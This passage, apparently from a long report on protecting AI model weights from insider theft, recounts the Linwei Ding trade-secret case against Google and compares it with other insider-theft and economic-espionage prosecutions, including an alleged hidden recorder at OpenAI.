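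Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific". That seems harsh for the first uploads, which were hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic, but fair for what happened in December. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but Google detected only the theft of the 66 files.

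The discovery depended heavily on Ding's own behavior, which is worrying for anyone guarding weights. He needed investors, so he advertised what he knew about Google's systems in front of an audience. An insider working for an intelligence service would have no reason to do that.

### The argument over secrecy

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers said that he had taken personal notes to remember his work, and that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that defense lawyer Grant Fondo said in closing arguments that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) adds that the figure included contractors.

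Fondo added that some documents had no confidentiality notice and that Google's labels were inconsistent. "No one seemed to know what the system was," he told the jury. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that his colleague Lora Krsulich had said Google marked material "Confidential" that plainly wasn't, including a picture of a cartoon. She also said that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents.

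The point about access conflicts with the prosecution's allegation that only staff with related duties could see the secrets. If more than 160,000 people could open a document, need-to-know access was not protecting it. Google could still point to its agreements and training, which applied to employees wherever the document was stored. The patent argument is stronger where it applies, because an owner cannot keep published information secret. But a patent on a chip or a network does not have to disclose every internal specification, so the argument could defeat the trade secret claims for some of the 105 documents but not others.

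The two sides also disagreed about the documents' value. Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle, and a defense expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could reproduce all or part of Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors replied that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Both claims could be true, since information can have economic value without being enough to reproduce a whole system.

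Finally, the defense stressed that Ding had done nothing with the files. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent them to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. They did show that in August 2023 he shared a video with MiraclePlus in which, they said, he explained technology built by Google. His inaction might have limited the damage, but a person can commit trade secret theft without using or selling the secrets.

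Ding also understood that the documents were confidential. In August 2022, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library and whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding answered that the requirements covered the documents but did not cover a person's knowledge after they left the job. He was right about general skills but wrong about memorized secrets, and he had also copied the documents.

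### What the jury decided

On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. The verdict form required jurors to mark which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) reports a later filing in which the defense said that jurors had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proved. These figures are the defense's own, and its total is larger than the 105 documents that prosecutors described at trial.

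If the count is right, 15 alleged secrets were enough for seven theft convictions, one for each category. The jurors didn't necessarily reject the other 97. Three hours is less than two minutes per document, so they may have stopped once they had found something in every category. They may also have thought the evidence for most of the documents was weak. Either way, the verdict shows that jurors found Google's measures reasonable for some documents in each category, not that they approved of its security as a whole.

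An AI company with a large internal library might have to prove secrecy document by document, and it could lose its claim to some documents if they were carelessly labeled or openly accessible. It would probably have less trouble proving that its weights are secret, because they are a single valuable asset that few employees need to copy.

Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan (order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

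The prosecution succeeded without Ding's statements to the FBI. Eighteen officers had come to his home at six in the morning, and agents had not read him his rights. In its *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded what he told them for that reason, but let prosecutors use the evidence from his devices. Much of the case consisted of company logs and Ding's chat messages, which were very useful for proving the theft even though they had not prevented it.

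### Why the espionage convictions failed

On the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. Ding first challenged these counts before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one.

Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he held that the word "espionage" in the section's title did not add a state sponsorship requirement that its text lacked. The text did not require disclosure either, and the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic. On this reading, someone who acts alone and is caught before handing anything over can still be guilty of economic espionage.

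The counts therefore went to trial, but Chhabria had already seen a weakness in them. He thought the case could proceed because prosecutors alleged that Zhisuan was offering its services to public universities and local governments. He found the theory that Ding wanted to advance China's national AI goals much weaker. He thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself, and he distinguished helping China as a country from helping its government.

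The argument after the verdict was about dates, because the law punishes theft committed with a particular intent, and that intent has to exist at the time of the theft. Someone who steals a design for private profit and decides months later to offer it to a ministry did not steal it for the ministry. This table lists the dates of Ding's copying alongside those of his dealings in China, taken from the indictment and The Wire China's account.

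| Period | Copying | Dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | First upload, 21 May | Video call with Rongshu's chairman |
| June 2022 to April 2023 | The uploads behind all 14 counts, 1 June to 17 April | Post at Rongshu; pitches to private investors |
| May 2023 | Last of the early uploads, 2 May | Application to MiraclePlus |
| September to November 2023 | None charged | Talks with Lingang Group, a state-owned company, and officials in Chongqing; Beijing presentation |
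| December 2023 | 66 more files uploaded; earlier files downloaded to a personal computer | Application to a Shanghai talent program; memo on selling to government agencies |

Nearly all the evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state, though not trivial, dates from September 2023 or later, at least four months after the charged uploads ended. Ding told MiraclePlus's founder that Lingang would put 10 million yuan into the company if he also took part. In his application to the talent program, a government scheme to attract experts from abroad, Ding wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* states that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

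Prosecutors tried to connect this evidence to the theft in two ways. First, they argued that Ding had planned to work with state bodies all along. Prosecutor Casey Boome said a reasonable jury could trace the plan back to May 2022, and that it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could believe Ding had intended what he went on to do. Chhabria called this "too great a leap".

The rest of the story gives little support to Boome's inference, though people do often act on plans they made months before. During the uploads, Ding was working with a private start-up and pitching to venture capital firms, including IDG Capital and Sinovation Ventures. They turned him down in the spring of 2023, and he may have started to seek state-backed partners only because he still needed money and customers, a possibility that a jury could not rule out beyond a reasonable doubt.

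Prosecutors could also rely on Ding's download of the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer in December 2023. By then he was plainly seeking government business. If the download was itself a theft, he would have had the intent at the time of the act. At a hearing in June, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutor Molly Priedeman called the uploads and the download "different means of committing the same crime".

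Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same documents twice by moving them. He also said that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a theft. Fondo agreed that they could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial. The indictment also made their case harder, because the dates in every count stop at 17 April 2023. Its wording covers downloading secrets and possessing them while knowing that they are stolen, so prosecutors might have written a separate charge for December, though Chhabria might not have accepted it.

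Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. This required him to conclude that no rational jury could have found the required intent or knowledge, which is a difficult standard for a defendant to meet. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he reasoned that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reported that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

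Selling a computing platform to a state body would presumably benefit that body as well as the seller, and in 2025 Chhabria had let the case go forward on roughly that theory. So the timing seems to have mattered more than the commercial motive. A thief who had found a state-owned customer before copying the files would be in a much weaker legal position than Ding.

Ding's lack of organization also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026) argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that he meant to help a government. That makes sense for judging criminal guilt, but the acquittal is little evidence of how dangerous the theft was. Files that an engineer steals for private profit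 can still end up with a state, whether the engineer sells them later or a government takes them.

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500.

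The financial penalty equals about 13 months of the base salary Rongshu had offered Ding, which was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time). That does little to deter an engineer who hopes to found a valuable company. Prison, a felony record and the possible loss of a US green card are more serious, at least for someone who wants to keep living and working in the United States.

Ding was planning to leave the US. In the autumn of 2023 he told a colleague in China that he would not dare go back to the US for some time. He did return in late December, intending a short trip, and Google received the tip while he was in the country. If the tip had arrived ten days later, he would probably have been in Beijing, where an American court could not easily have reached him. A longer prison sentence would not have changed that, but a proper search of his upload history on 8 December might have.

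Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex reported in October 2026. Prosecutors may appeal the acquittal, and if they won, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial, but no such appeal appears to be public. The US government has sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

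## How insiders have taken secrets and how they were caught

An outside tip exposed Ding after Google's monitoring missed most of his copying. Other insiders drew attention by resigning or joining a rival, and one allegedly left a recorder where a colleague could find it. The table compares his case with six others. The entries for TSMC, the three chip engineers and OpenAI are allegations.

| Insider and employer | Access | Material | Time before anyone noticed | What exposed it | Outcome |
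|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Senior engineer on self-driving cars | About 14,000 files | At least half a year | Sale of his start-up to Uber, then a review of logs | 18 months in prison, none of it served; pardon |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Hardware engineer on self-driving cars | Design files, circuit boards and a server | Days | Resignation, then a review of logs | 120 days in prison |
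| Chenguang Gong, a defense research company | Manager of chip design | More than 3,600 files | Unclear; he copied for four weeks | Unclear | 46 months in prison |
| Two engineers and a former colleague, TSMC | Two had current access | Photographs of chip process documents | Up to two years | The company's monitoring | Charges in August 2025; prosecutors sought 7 to 14 years |
| Three chip engineers, Google and other companies | Staff access | Hundreds of files and photographs | Unclear | Google's security systems | Indictment in February 2026 |
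| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer with no right to enter the room | Recordings, files and photographs | Two days for the recorder | Staff found the recorder | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer | More than 1,000 documents | 19 months | A tip | Just under a year in prison |

### Engineers who left for a rival

In December 2015 Levandowski installed software to access a Google server full of hardware designs, then downloaded about 14,000 files. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, later alleged that he copied them to an external card and wiped his laptop. He resigned without notice in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber agreed to buy Otto that summer for a reported $680 million.

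Google's logs had recorded the download. According to Waymo's complaint, the speed of the Uber deal led Waymo to investigate. In December 2016, a supplier accidentally copied Waymo on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's. Waymo sued two months later. Uber already knew part of the story, because investigators hired to vet Levandowski before the purchase had learned in March 2016 that he still had Google files.

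Uber settled *Waymo v. Uber* in February 2018, after four days of trial, for shares worth about $245 million, but denied using Waymo's secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade secret theft for taking an internal progress report. Judge William Alsup called it the biggest trade secret crime he had seen and sentenced him to 18 months, but delayed his prison term until the pandemic eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving the sentence.

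Apple reacted much faster to Zhang. In April 2018, at the end of his paternity leave, he told his supervisor that he was moving to China to work for XPeng, an electric car company. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in security, who found that Zhang's network activity had been far higher than usual in the days before the meeting, with bulk searches and heavy downloading. Camera footage showed him leaving the campus with a large box. He admitted taking the material, and the FBI arrested him that July at San Jose's airport on his way to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022.

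Apple seems to have compared Zhang's downloads with his usual activity only after he resigned. If he had stayed, the downloads might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Gong's case involved much more sensitive material. A research company near Los Angeles hired him in January 2023 to manage the design of infrared sensors for detecting missile launches and protecting military aircraft. According to *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, he moved files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices from the end of March until the company dismissed him on 26 April. He transferred more than half of the 3,600 files after accepting a job at a competitor. Many had markings such as "PROPRIETARY" and "EXPORT CONTROLLED".

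An insider in his third month at a company that makes missile sensors was able to copy thousands of files onto ordinary storage devices, even though such a company presumably takes security seriously. Prosecutors valued the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Photographs of screens

An insider who photographs a screen leaves no record of a file transfer, though the computer may still record which documents were open. Two recent prosecutions involve this method.

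Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a former engineer at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, joined the equipment supplier Tokyo Electron and then asked former colleagues for details of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. They say he wanted to help Tokyo Electron win orders for its etching machines. Two engineers then working at TSMC allegedly let him photograph confidential documents at various times between late 2023 and early 2025. TSMC said its routine monitoring had detected the unauthorized activity. Prosecutors brought the case under a law that treats the theft of certain key technologies as a national security crime, and later also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the alleged theft.

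In the other case, US prosecutors have charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing chip secrets from Google and other companies. The law firm ALTO Litigation's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports that some of the allegations involve efforts to benefit foreign entities, including in Iran, and that the defendants allegedly hid their actions by signing false affidavits and photographing computer screens. According to prosecutors, Google's security systems detected one of the engineers moving files in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement saying she had shared nothing outside Google. She and her husband, an engineer at another chip company, then allegedly photographed hundreds of screens. Prosecutors say she took about two dozen of the photographs the night before the couple flew to Iran.

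Google accepted Ding's false statement about deleting his files four months after it received a similar statement from another insider. That earlier statement may also have been false, though Google may not have known it by then. Even so, an insider willing to steal has little reason to refuse to sign a false statement. A signed statement can later be used as evidence of dishonesty, but it doesn't help recover the files.

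An insider can steal algorithmic secrets by photographing them, since a training recipe may fit in a dozen pictures. But if each picture captured 5,000 bytes, copying a one-terabyte weights file would take 200 million pictures, so someone who wants the weights has to move the file itself.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, is charged over a hidden audio recorder rather than copied files. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished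 research and the company's dealings with government, and Alfozan was not authorized to enter it.

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan did a good deal of preparation. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports, citing the complaint, that he asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. Someone also allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. Nobody has announced charges against her.

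OpenAI did not confront anyone when it found the device. On 5 October a camera filmed a man, whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan, apparently looking behind the television. The same day, security staff allegedly found his unattended bag in another room, with his wallet and a second recorder inside. According to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and identify who had planted it. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him that day. Waiting a few days gave investigators evidence of who had planted the recorder, which they might not have obtained if the company had just removed it.

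#### Why prosecutors need not prove a trade secret

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications under the federal wiretap law, 18 U.S.C. § 2511, which protects private conversations whatever their content. They must show that he acted intentionally and that the speakers reasonably expected not to be recorded. They must also establish federal jurisdiction, and one way to do so is to show that the recording took place at a business whose work affects interstate commerce.

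Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone discussed a trade secret, that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect it, or that Alfozan meant to benefit somebody else. The recorded conversation could be about something as ordinary as catering, and OpenAI does not have to explain its secrets to a jury. An attempt is also enough, so the case does not depend on decrypting the device. However, the maximum sentence is five years, compared with ten for each count of trade secret theft.

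Federal law generally makes an exception for people who record conversations they take part in, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California usually requires everyone's consent. The federal exception would not cover a hidden recorder in a room Alfozan had no right to enter, but it could apply to any meetings he recorded while attending them.

#### What he is said to have taken

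After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Some news reports went further and said he took none of these things. OpenAI made its statement while the FBI was still investigating.

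Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on the defendant's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Many allegedly include discussion of "what may be trade secrets". *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports a further claim that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. If prosecutors are right about the September recordings, OpenAI found the device in two days but had missed several weeks of earlier recording.

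#### The Saudi connection

Prosecutors have stressed Alfozan's Saudi contacts in arguing that he should stay in jail, although he is not charged with espionage and the charge he faces does not require them to prove that a foreign government directed him. According to ABC News, they claim that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and baby son left the United States on tickets that a Saudi military official had allegedly booked.

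His lawyers have an ordinary explanation for most of this. They say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026). They also say that the military official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 cites the *Wall Street Journal*. A job offer from Saudi Arabia would also be unremarkable for an AI engineer. Still, the alleged recruitment came before the recorder was allegedly installed, whereas Ding's dealings with state bodies came after the copying that led to his charges. That sequence would help prosecutors if they brought an espionage charge, but they would still need evidence connecting the recordings to the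 Saudi government.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail. He was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay any bond the court set, an offer he compared to a blank check. On 24 November he approved release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense said prosecutors had conceded finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that they were still investigating.

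By 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke Alfozan's bond, while his lawyer said he was complying with its terms, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, will preside over the trial. At a hearing in November, Chhabria worried that the defense was not receiving all the evidence it should, Constantin reports. Prosecutors object to the defense's plan to review the evidence with Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

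### What gave them away

Nearly all of these people already had access to most of what they took or allegedly took. Levandowski had to install software to reach the design server, but he did not have to break in. The former TSMC engineer had lost his access and allegedly relied on friends who still had theirs. Alfozan is a partial exception. His job got him into the building, but he had no right to enter the conference room. Passwords and badge readers would have done little to stop any of them, because the company had issued the passwords and badges.

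Levandowski's and Zhang's departures exposed them indirectly, by giving their former employers a reason to check existing logs. Checking then is sensible because people often copy files just before they leave, as Gong did. But a company that checks only at departure will miss anyone who copies files early and stays. Ding, for example, remained at Google for nearly eight months after his main uploads ended.

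The two cases in which software raised the alarm, at TSMC and at Google in August 2023, are evidence that monitoring can work. But if the allegations are right, the TSMC photography may have gone on for most of two years. Cutting off an account also stops only new copying, and the Google engineer allegedly kept using copies she had already moved to her own devices.

When someone steals documents, a company can sometimes limit the damage even if it discovers the theft late. Levandowski's files were useful only to a team that spent years building cars, so Waymo had time to sue and negotiate a promise that Uber would not use its secrets. A thief with a copy of a model's weights could run them the same day, so a review of logs a week after an engineer resigns would identify the thief but come too late to prevent the model's use.

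Several of these people were also about to leave the country. Ding and Alfozan both had flights leaving within days, and Hanjuan Jin, the Motorola engineer, had reached the airport when customs officers stopped her with company documents in her luggage. Others have got away, including Weibao Wang, another former Apple engineer, who flew to China in 2018 on the day the FBI searched his home. He was out of prosecutors' reach when they announced charges against him in 2023 for allegedly stealing self-driving source code.

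### The insiders missing from the record

A theft appears in court records only if the owner notices it and reports it, despite the risk of exposing more secrets in court, and prosecutors think they can prove a crime. It also helps if the suspect is still in the country. Suppose, for illustration, that owners notice one insider theft in three and report half of those, and that prosecutors win convictions in half of the reported cases. Only one theft in twelve would then end in a conviction. Nobody knows the real figures, and they can't be calculated from court cases, which leave out the thefts that nobody noticed.

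Undetected thefts are unlikely to resemble the known ones. Ding advertised his knowledge on a stage in Beijing, and Alfozan allegedly left a second recorder in a bag with his identification. A more careful insider might copy a few relevant files a week as part of normal work, stay in the job for years and never approach a competitor. That insider would leave few of the signs that exposed the others, so these cases don't establish that thieves are usually clumsy or usually copy thousands of files at once.

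Gong's history suggests how much can stay hidden, since his earlier conduct might never have come to light if he had not copied 3,600 files in 2023. Investigators discovered that he had applied repeatedly to Chinese government talent programs between about 2014 and 2022, while working for several American technology companies. A 2020 proposal included a video that contained the model number of a sensor made by a defense company where he had worked until 2019. Prosecutors called the 2023 theft the culmination of a long pattern, but his guilty plea covered only one count of theft, so the earlier conduct remains the prosecution's account.

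Chung, the Boeing engineer, kept company papers at home for decades. The FBI became interested in him because agents investigating another engineer found a letter connecting Chung to a Chinese official. Neither Boeing's guards nor its document rules had led anyone to suspect him.

The time people took to notice these thefts is also a misleading guide to how long thefts usually go unnoticed. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to charge trade secret theft, so a theft discovered after eight years will often produce no criminal case. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, which is long compared with the other cases here, but the thefts that took longest to discover are the most likely to be missing.

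The cases show that people with no special training in espionage took valuable material from some of the best-resourced companies in the world using storage cards, cloud accounts and phones. A trained insider with help from an intelligence service should be able to do at least as well. The cases do not show that insiders are a bigger danger than outside hackers. An employee in California is easy to arrest and a hacker working for a foreign government usually is not, so most court cases would involve employees even if hackers were the bigger danger.

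### Whether the penalties deter

Judges in these cases gave sentences far below the maximum for theft of trade secrets. Gong received the longest sentence of the four people convicted, just under four years, with a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution. Zhang received 120 days. The sentences were short partly because federal sentencing guidelines depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, which is hard to establish when the FBI arrests the thief before he can use what he took.

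Punishment also comes late. Nearly six years passed between Zhang's resignation and his sentence, and more than four between Ding's first upload and his sentence. A leading model can be out of date within a year, so a thief could get the full benefit of the stolen material long before being sentenced.

Longer sentences would probably deter theft less than better detection would. At the illustrative one-in-twelve chance of conviction, an engineer who regards a year in prison, a felony record and a ruined career as a loss equivalent to $3 million faces an expected loss of $250,000 from stealing. A second year in prison might raise the loss to $3.5 million and the expected loss to about $290,000, because much of the harm comes from being convicted at all. If owners instead noticed two thefts in three, and nothing else changed, the expected loss would double to $500,000. Criminologists generally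 find that the likelihood of being caught also deters other crimes more than the length of the sentence does.

The engineer would weigh that risk against what the theft could bring. A small risk of prison may deter someone who only wants a slightly better job, particularly if they are well paid and could get the job honestly. Founders stand to gain much more. Levandowski sold a company less than a year after leaving Google, and the roughly $120 million in bonuses that Google had paid him evidently did not deter him.

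Losing money has probably been a stronger threat than prison in some of these cases. Arbitrators ordered Levandowski to pay Google about $179 million for breaching his duties when he left, and he filed for bankruptcy. Unvested stock may work similarly, since an employee who is caught stands to lose it. If prosecutors have described Alfozan's messages accurately, his stock kept him at OpenAI, but that also meant he remained an insider.

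These threats deter only people who expect to stay within reach of American courts and to care about an American career. A foreign government could offer an insider a job, a home and protection from extradition, and could easily pay more than the fines in these cases. It could also threaten the insider's relatives, and the insider might then give little weight to a few years in a US prison.

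## Prosecuting theft for a foreign state

In an economic espionage case, the victim's records usually prove the theft. Proving that the thief knew or intended that a foreign state would benefit often depends on messages, contracts and company files abroad, and American courts can rarely force anyone there to hand over documents or testify. In Linwei Ding's case, nearly all the evidence on this point dated from after the charged uploads. Prosecutors have done better when someone wrote down the link to the foreign state before the theft.

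### An intelligence officer who asked for a list of files

Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2017, using a false name, he arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and paid him $3,500 plus travel costs. Xu wanted the technology behind GE's composite jet engine fan, which no competitor had managed to copy. The FBI found out about the trip and persuaded the engineer to keep writing to Xu under its direction.

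Xu sent the engineer technical questions, then asked for a directory of the files on his work laptop. The engineer sent one that GE had approved. In April 2018 Xu traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and Belgian police arrested Xu. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* calls him the first Chinese government intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. Prosecutors had Xu's messages to the engineer, the engineer's testimony and material from online backups of Xu's phones.

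In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. Because prosecutors could charge an attempt, the FBI did not have to let a real secret leave GE. Xu's 20-year sentence exceeded the maximum for any single count, so the judge must have made some of the terms consecutive.

Xu served about a third of his sentence. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024, and he returned to China in exchange for Americans held there. The exchange also included Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen who had lived in Chicago and been sentenced to eight years for acting as an unregistered foreign agent. According to the Justice Department, Xu had asked Ji for biographical information on engineers and scientists whom the service might recruit, some of whom worked for defense contractors.

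American authorities can seldom arrest recruiters like Xu, so prosecutors usually have to rely on the people the recruiters tried to recruit, or on what both sides wrote.

### Applications, business plans and contracts

Most defendants in these cases are employees with business interests in China. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power in New York State, also ran turbine companies in China. In 2014 GE discovered that he had copied more than 19,000 files to an external drive. He said he had deleted them, much as Ding later told Google. GE became suspicious again in 2017, when it found encrypted files on his computer, and installed software to record his activity. In July 2018 he hid turbine files inside the data of a photograph of a sunset and emailed the photograph to himself.

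Prosecutors argued that Zheng's companies had received support from the Chinese government and arranged research agreements with state institutions. He also belonged to Thousand Talents, a Chinese government talent program. After a four-week trial in 2022, a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen called the case "textbook economic espionage," but Judge Mae D'Agostino sentenced Zheng to only two years in prison and a $7,500 fine, as Manufacturing Business Technology reported.

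Ji Wang, a scientist at the glass company Corning, had also applied to the Thousand Talents program. He had worked on a five-year, $11.4 million project, funded by Corning and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to develop optical fibers for high-powered lasers. According to the Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*, he stole hundreds of files from the project around 1 July 2016, ten days after applying.

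By then Wang had been negotiating for at least 18 months with Chinese government bodies, which were to invest tens of millions of dollars in his fiber business and become shareholders. He sent one of them a business plan that advertised fibers for use on tanks. Prosecutors said he had acted for personal profit, as Ding did, but Wang had already chosen state investors when he took the files. In November 2025 a jury convicted him of two counts of economic espionage, one count of trade secret theft, and one count each of attempted economic espionage and attempted trade secret theft. The court scheduled his sentencing for 15 April 2026.

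Joining a talent program is not in itself a crime, and many applicants have stolen nothing. An application is useful evidence because it is dated and submitted to a government. It may show what the applicant offered and expected in return, but prosecutors still have to prove the theft.

A contract can serve the same purpose. Walter Liew, the engineer in the DuPont pigment case, made contracts worth about $28 million with companies in China's state-owned Pangang Group, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Prosecutors said Chinese officials had made DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide a national priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Liew to get it. Prosecutors therefore had a request from the state, a paying customer and stolen technology that matched the request. Liew's 2014 conviction was part of the first federal jury verdict for economic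 espionage, and he was sentenced to 15 years.

### When evidence of a foreign handler was not enough

Prosecutors thought they had similar evidence against John Rogers, a former senior adviser at the Federal Reserve. They said he met Hummin Lee, a Chinese intelligence operative, in hotel rooms in China under the pretense of teaching classes, and brought information Lee had asked for. The Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced* reports that he removed classification markings from documents before emailing them to his personal account. He also allegedly received about $450,000 from a Chinese university as a part-time professor, according to American Banker's *Former Federal Reserve advisor indicted for economic espionage*.

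Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reported that a jury acquitted Rogers in February 2026 of conspiring to steal the information. It convicted him only of lying to investigators by telling them he had "never" shared restricted information outside the central bank. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but they may have doubted that briefing papers on interest rates were trade secrets, or that Rogers had agreed to steal them. Messages from a handler may show where information was going, but not that it meets the legal definition of a trade secret.

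Rogers still received 38 months in prison for the lie, longer than Zheng's sentence for conspiring to commit economic espionage. Prosecutors have several such charges that don't require proof of a trade secret. In September 2026 Thomas Pauken, an American who had lived in China, received two years for acting as an agent of a foreign government inside the United States, according to the Justice Department's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026). Sentences can be much longer when the material concerns national defense. Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor accused of selling such information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, received 200 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. That charge would be hard to use for a private company's model weights, because it generally covers information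 that the government keeps closely held.

Ordinary trade secret theft can also bring a long sentence, even when prosecutors prove nothing about a foreign state. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defense contractor, sold components of hacking tools to a Russian broker. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison and had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury watches, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors with a strong theft case but weak evidence about a foreign government may lose little by leaving that government out of the charges.

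### State-owned companies in the dock

Prosecutors may find it easy to prove a state-owned company's link to a government, but harder to prove what the company itself knew and did. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, had agreed to develop chips with UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Prosecutors alleged that engineers who moved to UMC from the American company Micron brought Micron's designs for the project. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine.

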